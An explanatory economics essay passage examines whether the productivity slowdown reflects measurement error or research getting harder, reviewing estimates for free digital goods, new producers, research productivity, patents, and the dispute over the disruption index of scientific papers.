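Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, propose a broader measure that adds the value of free and new goods to GDP. They estimate that value by offering people money to give up a service, and they carry out some of the deals so that participants have a reason to answer honestly. The median American user wanted about $38 to go without Facebook for a month. They estimate that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 points a year to welfare growth between 2004 and 2017, and that better smartphones added about 0.63 points a year, which would offset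 a third of the slowdown. The smartphone figure is much less reliable because it depends on a laboratory study of phone cameras at a Dutch university.

Newer estimates of the total value of digital goods are larger than those Syverson had. In a talk also called *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) valued ten popular digital goods at $1.29 trillion a year in the United States. Preliminary results from a survey of about 33,000 Americans put the value of 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month per person, or 18% of average income. Across some 260 million adults, that would be about $2.8 trillion a year, roughly the size of Syverson's gap.

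The match is misleading, because Syverson's figure covers output that should have been added since 2004, and Americans already had email, search engines and online shopping by then. The $900 figure also does not account for substitution between categories, such as reading more news after losing social media. Some use of these services may not benefit people at all. Brynjolfsson cites research attributing 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control.

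Respondents to the same survey placed some of the highest values on electricity and running water at home. Both spread during the decades of fast growth, and GDP undervalues them too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparable estimates for the arrival of radio or television, so they can show that GDP misses a great deal but not that it misses more than it used to.

An older estimate by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh is more useful here because it measures the gains added each year. According to Byrne and colleagues, it implies that free digital services were worth 0.3 percentage points of annual growth in business output between 2002 and 2011. Even if earlier free services added nothing, that is only about a sixth of the slowdown.

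Generative AI is now adding to these gains. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP, and the economic value of generative AI* (2025) quotes an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, who report that American users in late 2024 wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. Across 82 million users, that is $97 billion a year, or 0.33% of GDP. Most of that value appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so it added perhaps 0.15 points a year to welfare, too late to affect the slowdown after 2004.

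### When new producers replace old ones

A larger error occurs mostly outside the technology industry. When a product disappears and its maker offers no successor, the Bureau of Labor Statistics usually assumes that its price changed as much as the prices of similar products still on sale. But products often disappear because a rival has brought out something better or cheaper. If a new restaurant drives an old one out of business, the Bureau applies the price rise at the surviving restaurants to the one that closed, so the index omits the improvement that drew customers to the new restaurant.

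Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in the full study behind Klenow's article, estimated this error from market shares. If new producers offered no better value than surviving ones, the survivors' share of the market would stay constant. Under their model,

missing growth = ln(survivors' earlier share ÷ survivors' later share) ÷ (σ − 1)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily customers switch when relative prices change. If σ is 3 and the survivors' share shrinks by 1%, the statistics have missed about 0.5% of growth. A higher σ gives a lower estimate, because a small advantage is then enough to attract many customers.

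Sales figures don't exist for every business, so Aghion and colleagues instead used US Census data on employment at individual shops, restaurants and factories. They estimate that official figures understated growth by 0.48 percentage points a year in 1996–2005 and 0.65 points in 2006–2013. Measured productivity growth fell by 1.7 points between those periods, so the increase in the error explains a tenth of the slowdown. Hotels, restaurants and shops account for more than 60% of the missing growth, perhaps because national chains were opening many outlets.

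These results depend heavily on the choice of data. Using payrolls instead of employment raises missing growth from 0.31 to 0.73 points, enough to explain a quarter of the slowdown. Counting new sites as soon as they open, instead of after five years, lowers missing growth from 0.27 to 0.14 points and makes the slowdown worse. The estimate for health care is especially uncertain. Klenow's 2017 summary attributes about a sixth of all missing growth to health care, but the 2018 version puts it at zero because it assumes that patients switch between providers with complete ease.

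### How much of the slowdown is error

Adding the main estimates together gives a rough total for the growth that official American figures miss.

| Growth missed, percentage points a year | About 1995–2005 | After about 2005 | Effect of correction on the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology and intangibles (Byrne and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.31 larger |
| Imports, fracking, internet access, online shopping (Byrne and colleagues) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 smaller |
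| Better products from new producers (Aghion and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.17 smaller |
| Total | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | almost none |

The total is approximate, since the rows may overlap and the two studies measure productivity differently. But it suggests that true growth was almost a percentage point a year faster than official growth both before and after 2005, so the slowdown was about as large as it looks. Using the payroll figures would shrink the slowdown by about 0.3 points, or a sixth. Adding another 0.3 points for free digital services would bring the reduction to about a third, though that adjustment reflects well-being more than the productivity of firms. Only the smartphone estimate would make the reduction much larger, and no one has a matching figure for the decade before.

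There is less evidence on the slowdown of the 1970s. Free digital services can't have caused it, because they didn't exist then. Errors in information technology prices can't have contributed much either. Byrne and colleagues' alternative price indexes imply nearly the same error before and after 1978. The technology's share of business investment doubled to 24%, but business investment is only about an eighth of GDP, so the growth missed each year would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points, while measured labour productivity growth fell by 1.1. But the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure. Construction, whose price index is doubtful, is one possible source of error. Measurement error may therefore explain more of the first slowdown than of the second.

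## Why growth per researcher has fallen

Most of the slowdown remains after the statistics are corrected, so economists still have to explain why growth slowed while the number of researchers multiplied. Many conclude that new ideas have become harder to find. Their critics mostly accept the figures but dispute what those figures measure.

### Romer's model and its successor

Paul Romer published the best-known model of research and growth in 1990. It rests on a peculiarity of ideas, which is that any number of people can use the same one at once. Let A be the stock of ideas and S the number of researchers. Researchers build on everything already known, so Romer assumed that they produce δ × S × A new ideas a year, where δ is a constant that measures how good they are at research. Dividing by A gives

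growth rate of A = δ × S

If a million researchers produce growth of 2% a year, two million produce 4%. A country that permanently raised its number of researchers would permanently grow faster.

Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the United States had not followed Romer's model, in which growth rises in proportion to research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) developed the point with evidence from particular industries, and the 2017 working paper version gives the detailed figures. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Growth should have risen 23-fold too, but TFP growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

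To fit these facts, Bloom and colleagues use an equation with one extra term:

growth rate of A = δ × S × A^(−β)

In practice A is TFP, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as A rises. If β is zero, the last term equals 1 and the equation is Romer's. If β is 3 and A grows by 1% a year, A^(−3) shrinks by about 3% a year, so the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year to keep growth at 1%. If their number stopped growing, growth would fall to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century, without ever reaching zero. If their number kept growing by 3% a year, a one-off doubling on top of that would double growth at first, but growth would then return to its old rate, leaving A 26% higher than it would have been otherwise.

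The number of researchers can't outgrow the population for ever. In the long run, growth in this model equals population growth divided by β, so a population growing by 1% a year could sustain growth of only 0.33% with a β of 3, but 2% with a β of 0.5. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, because research drives growth but population sets its long-run rate. Growth may not be steady either. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which innovation can swing between good and bad periods if existing knowledge hinders new discoveries strongly enough. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility, not an estimate.

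Growth can continue despite falling research productivity if research effort rises fast enough to make up for the decline. This happened between the 1930s and the 1960s, when research productivity fell about fivefold but American productivity grew fast. Research productivity fell another eightfold by the 2000s. In the model, growth slows when research effort grows more slowly, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the recent slowdown. Their figures imply that effort grew by perhaps 2.5% a year between the 1980s and the 2000s, against 4.3% over the whole period. With their β of 3.4, the difference would eventually take about half a percentage point off annual TFP growth. That is a large part of the slowdown, but the model predicts a gradual decline, whereas Fernald found sharp breaks in 1973 and the mid-2000s.

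### Counting researchers

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, instead of counting people. If firms spend $20 billion in a year when such a graduate earns $100,000 on average, they employ 200,000 effective researchers. For the whole economy, the spending figure also includes software, books, music and films, because these are also creations that many people can use at once.

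Dividing research spending by consumer prices would be simpler, but it would make research productivity appear to fall even if it hadn't. Wages rise faster than prices as a country gets richer, so a laboratory with the same staff, doing equally good work, costs more each year even after adjusting for inflation. Using spending also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided employers pay them less.

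Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas. Allowing for a moderate amount of duplication reduces the estimated decline in the whole economy's research productivity from 5.3% to 4.1% a year.

### Chips, crops and diseases

Research could appear less productive in figures for the whole economy even if research on each product were as productive as ever, because a larger economy makes more kinds of product and researchers may spread themselves over all of them. Several economists proposed models in which this happens in the late 1990s. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at research on single products and diseases. The ranges in the table show how much their results depend on which research they count.

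| Measure of progress | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold |
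| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | between a 1.7-fold rise and a 4-fold fall |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5- to 14-fold | 1.2- to 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 6- to 16-fold | 8- to 23-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold |

A famous example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. By 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That figure ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which firms are counted and how their research budgets are divided. Nintil noted that Intel dominates the spending totals, and that its rival AMD had improved its chips faster in recent years while spending far less. But when Nintil counted only the manufacturer TSMC and its equipment suppliers,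 research effort still rose eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

Chips are also the case where research got harder most slowly relative to progress. Research productivity fell by 7% a year while density grew by 35%, which gives a β of 0.2. Each doubling of density raised the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by only about 15%. For the economy as a whole, where β is 3.4, a doubling of TFP would raise the number needed more than tenfold. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because the industry kept adding researchers. It presumably did so because better chips were worth so much to everyone else.

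For crops, the larger numbers in the table cover only research on seeds, while the smaller ones also include research on pesticides and other crop protection. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, rising fairly steadily, while research spending rose sharply. Cotton is an exception if research on crop protection is included.

Research budgets for single diseases are hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting scientific publications, either all those about a disease or only those reporting clinical trials. They measured progress as the years of life saved by falling death rates. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier for a while before it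 becomes harder. These figures are weaker evidence than those for chips and crops, because researchers may publish more papers for the same amount of work.

Bloom and colleagues also examined firms listed on the stock market, measuring progress by growth in sales, employment or market value. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by around 10% a year on average. But young firms tend to grow faster than old ones, so some of the decline may come from firms ageing.

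### Percentages or amounts

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, objected in *Must-Read* (2017) that the chip result is hardly surprising. By his count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add far more density than the first did. An earlier draft of the study had put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, and DeLong saw no reason to call that "harder", or to treat constant percentage growth as normal just because the equations are easy to write down. Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a given percentage, and say a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

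Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argued in his 2022 paper "Additive Growth" that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge without multiplying it, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly constant amounts. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% after fifty years, even though the annual gain stays the same.

The Bergeaud figures given earlier allow a rough check of additive growth. With American TFP set at 100 in 1950, it gained about 2.1 points a year until 1975 and 1.9 points a year from 1975 to 2022. Most of the post-war slowdown therefore disappears when growth is measured in points rather than percentages, although the gain was only 1.4 points a year after 2005. The yearly gain also rose before 1950, from about 0.4 points in 1890–1913 to 1.6 points in 1913–1950. Additive growth describes the post-war decades well,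 but the theory would have to explain what raised the yearly gain before then.

Research productivity has fallen for the economy as a whole even when gains are measured in amounts rather than percentages. Yearly gains since 2005 have been slightly smaller than those of 1913–1950, while research effort is more than 20 times greater, so the gain per researcher has fallen more than 20-fold. Crop yields only doubled, so measuring their gains in bushels per acre would roughly halve the declines in the table, and most would remain large. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues already measure progress in amounts, because life expectancy has long risen by a steady number of years per decade. DeLong's objection is right about chips, where the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously, but it doesn't apply to slower-moving technologies.

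Nintil draws a different conclusion from the same evidence. No plausible choice of data gives constant research productivity, and the trend looks much the same throughout the century, so perhaps science has always worked this way and constant productivity was never a sensible assumption. If so, the decline doesn't suggest that researchers have become worse at their jobs, but growth would still require just as much research effort.

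### Who becomes a researcher

A profession that expands quickly may have to recruit people less suited to it. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the number of American researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. It also estimates that their average ability fell by 49%, which would mean that total research ability only about tripled.

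No survey measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Researchers who later leave the field earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people who are close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. Researchers' earnings have also become more unequal since 1960, as expected if the field took in a wider range of people. Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. Researchers are a smaller share of graduates than they used to be.

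Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average graduate's pay. This was meant to account for less able researchers, since they are paid less. Ekerdt and Wu object that the average graduate's pay falls along with the average graduate's ability. Suppose that ability halves, and pay with it. A laboratory then needs twice as many people to do the same work, at the same total cost. Dividing that cost by the lower average wage makes research effort appear to double, though the amount of ability employed has not changed. Bloom and colleagues recognized that a change in who goes to college could distort their measure, and they got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the pay of able researchers may have risen faster than average income.

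Ekerdt and Wu (2026) provide some more direct evidence in an appendix that compares two groups of Americans, one followed by a government survey since 1979 and the other since 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores on a military aptitude test, while the scores of other workers did not shift in the same way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 40% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year and field of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the gap may partly reflect experience, since newer inventors may have to spend longer learning what is already known.

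If Ekerdt and Wu are right, part of the fall in research productivity is temporary, because average ability stops falling once researchers stop growing as a share of the workforce. The difficulty that β measures, however, keeps increasing. Counting researchers without adjusting for ability gives a β of about 1.8 for 1960–2017. Adjusting for ability cuts it to about 1, which nearly doubles the model's predicted long-run growth rate, adding about 0.5 percentage points a year. The estimate of 49% depends on an assumed distribution of talent and on survey data from the 1990s onwards that Ekerdt and Wu project back to 1960. Even if it is correct, it explains only a twofold fall in productivity per researcher, while the number of researchers rose sixfold.

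### Patents as a count of ideas

All the estimates for the whole economy use growth in output as a measure of new ideas, on the assumption that if research rises and growth doesn't, each researcher must be finding fewer. But growth also depends on regulation, competition, demand and how widely ideas spread. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together.

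*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. It uses American patents to count ideas, and matches the patents to Census Bureau records of all US private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Because patents vary greatly in quality, it also counts "breakthroughs" (patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones) and citations by other firms.

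Their data reproduce the puzzle, with inflation-adjusted research spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Yet patents per dollar of research rose by about half. They adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than wages, which makes measured research effort grow faster and should make any decline easier to find. Patents per dollar did fall among publicly listed firms, which earlier studies relied on heavily. But those firms account for a shrinking share of patents, and the share held by manufacturers, which earlier work also often studied, fell from over 70% to 30%. The new result also leaves out some firms, because research spending is known only for those in government surveys, and they hold about 60% of patents.

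Fort and colleagues then compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.5% more patents, and by 2012–2016 it obtained about 4.6% more. The elasticity of patents to research spending thus nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.48. It was flat or rising in almost all their other tests, including those that measured research by the pay of laboratory or professional staff.

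Fort and colleagues found only limited evidence that firms' research has become less productive. They estimated how many patents the average firm obtained in each five-year period, after adjusting for its research. Only two of the 18 versions of this test, each using different measures, showed a clear, lasting decline. But one of those two used the most familiar measures, patents granted and research spending, and it showed patents growing much more slowly than spending predicted. Citations showed no such shortfall, and breakthroughs showed one only in the later years. Breakthroughs rose sharply with personal computers and the internet, then fell, and had begun to recover by the end of the data.

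The second step, from ideas to growth, did not weaken either. In 1977–1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster increased its sales per worker 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. If firms had merely begun to patent more trivial inventions, this link should have weakened. The link may not be causal, since a firm that is doing well for other reasons may both patent more and sell more.

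Fort and colleagues used a similar estimate to break down the sales growth of patenting firms. All figures are approximate percentages and cover five years.

| Period | Total sales growth | From the firm's own patents | From employment | From other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
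| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

(The figure for 1987–1992 is too high, because the Census began to cover finance in 1992.)

Patents added to growth in every period, while other factors subtracted from it after 2007. Recessions partly explain this, since other factors also did badly in 1977–1982, but other factors still subtracted from growth in 2012–2017, when the economy was expanding.

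Research spending tripled, but the contribution from patents did not rise. Fort and colleagues explain that more research raises the number of new patents, but not necessarily the growth rate of a firm's patent stock. As the stock grows, a firm needs more new patents each year to increase it by the same percentage. This is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fort and colleagues count inventions, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage gains in productivity.

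### Unpatented ideas and spillovers

Firms keep many ideas as trade secrets, and others, such as a better way to run a warehouse, may never produce a patent. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become scarcer. They take some reassurance from the steady link between patents and growth, but this evidence is weak because it covers only patented ideas.

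Spillovers between firms are a more serious complication. Much of an invention's value goes to other firms that learn from it, and in Romer's model this borrowing sustains growth. The study measures how a firm's patents affect its own sales, so any benefit to other firms falls under "other factors", the part that shrank. If ideas now spread less easily, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping them from rivals, research could benefit the firm that pays for it as much as ever and still do less for the economy.

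Fort and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it. "Other factors" is a residual, like TFP, so it also includes the effects of weak demand, regulation and American firms moving production abroad. Their evidence makes it much less likely that firms' laboratories have simply become bad at inventing, but it doesn't show how much of the missing growth is due to ideas no longer spreading and how much to each invention mattering less in an economy that already has so many.

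## Whether the easy discoveries have already been made

Economists and scientists have suggested three causes within research itself for the fall in growth per researcher. The best opportunities may be gone, researchers may have more to learn before they can contribute, or the institutions that fund and employ them may have got worse.

### Inventions that happen only once

Gordon argues that growth slowed after 1970 because many of the changes behind the earlier fast growth could happen only once. A household that already has running water, for example, gains much less from a better tap. The examples in his 2012 paper include travel, which sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and running water, which freed women from carrying water home in buckets. Heating and air conditioning made indoor temperatures comfortable all year. Electricity, the combustion engine and modern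 sanitation made these changes possible.

Cowen calls gains of this kind "low-hanging fruit". In *The Great Stagnation*, he also includes free land and clever children who had never had much schooling, so part of his explanation is not about discovery.

The theory is hard to refute, because any slowdown seems to fit it, but the long historical record counts against its simplest version. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* points out that if used-up opportunities were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had almost everything left to discover. Instead, it sped up over the long run. The post accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that people's ability to find them has usually improved even faster. This is a good reason not to expect permanent decline. It doesn't show that early discoveries were hard, though, since there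 were few hunter-gatherers and none of them did research for a living.

New tools are another difficulty for the theory, because a microscope or a DNA sequencer allows discoveries that nobody could have made before, so the supply of easy discoveries can grow. People can also combine old ideas into new ones. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose view Shkliarevsky (2022) summarizes in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, think that most innovation now consists of such combinations, and that people can't work through them fast enough. Ten ideas form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But most pairs are useless, and if finding the good ones takes more and more work, discovery has become harder even though there are more possibilities.

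Some fields clearly have become easier for a time. Cancer research grew more productive until the mid-1980s, and breakthrough patents surged with personal computers and the internet. But a new field would refute Gordon's theory only if it produced gains as large and lasting as those from electricity and running water. Computing, the best candidate since 1970, raised American productivity growth for only about a decade, so the theory has passed this one test so far.

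### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern, proposed a different reason why discovery might get harder. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. Researchers can study for longer, which shortens their working lives, or specialize, which makes them depend on colleagues who know the rest.

Jones tested this on American inventors in a 2009 paper, "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'". According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, the paper found that inventors need more training and specialize more, teams are growing, and patents per researcher have declined. Each decade, the age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17%, and inventors became about 6% less likely to switch fields between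 patents.

These trends are real but too slow to explain most of the fall in research productivity. Suppose they had held for the seventy years from the 1930s to the 2000s, a much longer period than Jones studied. Inventors would have started about four years later, losing a tenth of a forty-year career, and teams would have become three times as large. Even if three people now achieved only what one person used to, output per researcher would have fallen a little more than threefold, whereas Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, similarly concludes that the number of people doing research has grown a great deal, even after a discount for the extra years of training.

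The burden may do some harm that this calculation leaves out, for example if specialists overlook a useful idea in a neighbouring field. On the other hand, teams may have grown for other reasons, such as costly equipment and cheap communication. Knowledge also becomes easier to learn as teachers simplify it. Students now learn in a term the calculus that Newton and Leibniz took years to work out.

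### Grants, caution and paperwork

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy appears to blame federal funding agencies and universities for the slowdown, according to Ritter, while many economists think discovery has become harder. The science writer Philip Ball lists scientists' long-standing complaints about these institutions: review panels prefer safe and mediocre proposals, young researchers have little reason to take risks, and scientists spend too much of their time on administration and applying for money. Erin Leahey, a sociologist at the University of Arizona, told Advanced Science News, in *With fewer disruptive studies, is science becoming an echo chamber?*, that she feels lazy and guilty when she reads a book, though reading is her job. According to an essay in UnHerd (2023), blaming a shortage of discoveries absolves scientists and their institutions of responsibility.

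The White House office published proposed remedies in 2026 that include less paperwork, longer funding for exceptional researchers and alternatives to review by consensus, according to ITIF's *US science system needs reform not arbitrary funding cuts* (2026). One alternative is the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject.

Funding rules probably affect what scientists discover. In a 2011 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people rather than projects and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary federal grants. The institute may have picked better scientists, but the comparison is among the best evidence for funding reform.

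Bad institutions can explain a decline only if they have got worse, and there is little evidence that they have. In surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American universities and funding agencies, researchers reported spending 42% of their federally funded research time on administrative tasks in 2005 and 44% in 2018. That is a large burden, but it hardly grew over those years, and the surveys don't go back further.

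Another possible cause of the slowdown is the ageing of university faculties. A 2026 article in *Science* by Cui and colleagues argued that older scientists overturn fewer established ideas, and that the renewal of American science slowed after the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, found this unconvincing. The main evidence was that American scientists began to cite older work than British scientists did, but the difference was only about three months and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. The average age of cited work had also been rising in both countries for decades.

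A larger problem for the institutional explanation is that research productivity also fell in computer chips and seeds, where companies do much of the research and don't need a grant panel's approval. Research productivity also fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, when the federal grant system was new or did not yet exist. Federal research is still a worthwhile investment. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal non-defence research spending adds $2 to $5 to GDP over three decades. Institutional decline may well have slowed academic science, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of such a long and widespread fall.

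### How scientists rate Nobel-winning discoveries

All this evidence measures science by its effect on patents, products or the economy. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to judge the discoveries themselves. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, they showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of a physicist choosing between giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize) and the Compton effect (1927 prize). Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often the scientists preferred a discovery from each decade.

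Physicists gave the highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when general relativity and quantum mechanics were developed, and generally lower ones to later work. In chemistry and medicine, ratings rose slightly over the century. The blog Nanopolitan (2018) calls the article click-bait but quotes its summary, that progress is "barely keeping pace with the past" despite vast increases in time and money.

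The survey compares only the best few discoveries of each decade, so it doesn't measure science's total output. The importance of older discoveries has also had longer to become clear, and every physicist learns the famous ones as a student. Even so, it is disappointing that the quality of the best discoveries stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists grew many times over.

The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committee had mostly been honouring work from the 1970s and 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes a passage in which Collison and Nielsen took the shortage of prizes for later work as a bad sign. According to Clancy, about 90% of prizes before the 1970s went to papers from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the figure was closer to 50%. The longer wait could mean that recent discoveries are weaker.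 It could also mean that good discoveries are accumulating faster than the committee can reward them, since each prize can go to at most three people a year.

### Counting disruptive papers

Citations let researchers study far more than a few hundred prizewinners. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) analysed 25 million papers from 1945–2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976–2010. They reasoned that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite the discovery without citing the work it built on.

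Their measure is the consolidation-disruption (CD) index. To score a paper, they look at the next five years and count three groups of later papers. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. Then

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

*How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (Yang, 2026) gives a small example in which three papers cite a work but not its references (F), two cite both (B), and one cites only the references (R). The score is (3 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.17. If all five papers that cite the work had ignored its references, the score would be 0.83. If all five had also cited a reference, it would be −0.83. The score can range from −1 to 1.

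Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham used existing theorems to develop a method for calculating the structure of electrons. It scores −0.22, although it also contributed to a Nobel Prize.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" also gave way to "improve" and "enhance" in titles. The number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same, but their share fell because researchers published many more papers that were less disruptive.

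The index is a questionable measure of discovery. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on how some viruses copy RNA into DNA scores −0.55, or strongly "consolidating", yet it upset the common belief that genetic information flows only from DNA to RNA. Larrègue and Gingras note that a paper can score 0.33 based on only three later papers. They also used the data behind the *Science* article on ageing to calculate each country's share of disruptive papers, which was highest in Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), compared with 26.9% in China. They suspect that the index reflects local citation habits, such as replacing famous Western references with national ones.

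### The dispute over missing references

When a paper has no recorded references, B and R are both zero, so the score is F ÷ F, which is 1. An editorial with a single citation therefore counts as maximally disruptive, and so does an ordinary paper whose references are missing from the database.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 in the original data. A fault in the plotting software had hidden them from charts of the score distribution, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had scored 1 and had no recorded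 references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors are more common in older records, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics had relied on a poor database. The original study used Web of Science, a paid database, while the critics sampled papers from an open alternative called SciSciNet. About a fifth of the SciSciNet entries that Park and colleagues could match to better records were not research, and the database included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had correctly recorded the references of 45.

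This reply works better against the hand-checked sample than against the main result. Holst and colleagues also removed the perfect scores from the original Web of Science data, and the decline in papers nearly disappeared there too. But this correction is imprecise because it also discards papers whose perfect scores were accurate.

Park and colleagues used the critics' statistical model, which keeps all the papers but adjusts for those with no recorded references. The predicted score of papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this a large decline, about equal to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. But the unadjusted averages had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so most of the original decline disappears after the adjustment. This comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes,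 such as longer reference lists. For patents, the adjusted fall was 0.155, roughly half the original. The small gap between average and Nobel-winning papers may also mean that the index is a poor measure of great discoveries.

*Nature* published both sides of the dispute in August 2026. The critique's new title made the more cautious claim that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, but VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, announced that the decline remains and is large. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved but that a possible compromise was emerging.

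### Longer reference lists

The index may also fall because authors now cite more papers. The more references a paper has, the more likely later authors are to cite one of them alongside it, which lowers its score. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) cites work by Huang and Xie, who argue that scores decline mechanically for this reason. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Alexander Petersen and colleagues claimed that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Patents have a separate problem. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that Macher and colleagues found many citations missing from the patent data, and that disruption increased in several computing-related fields once they restored them.

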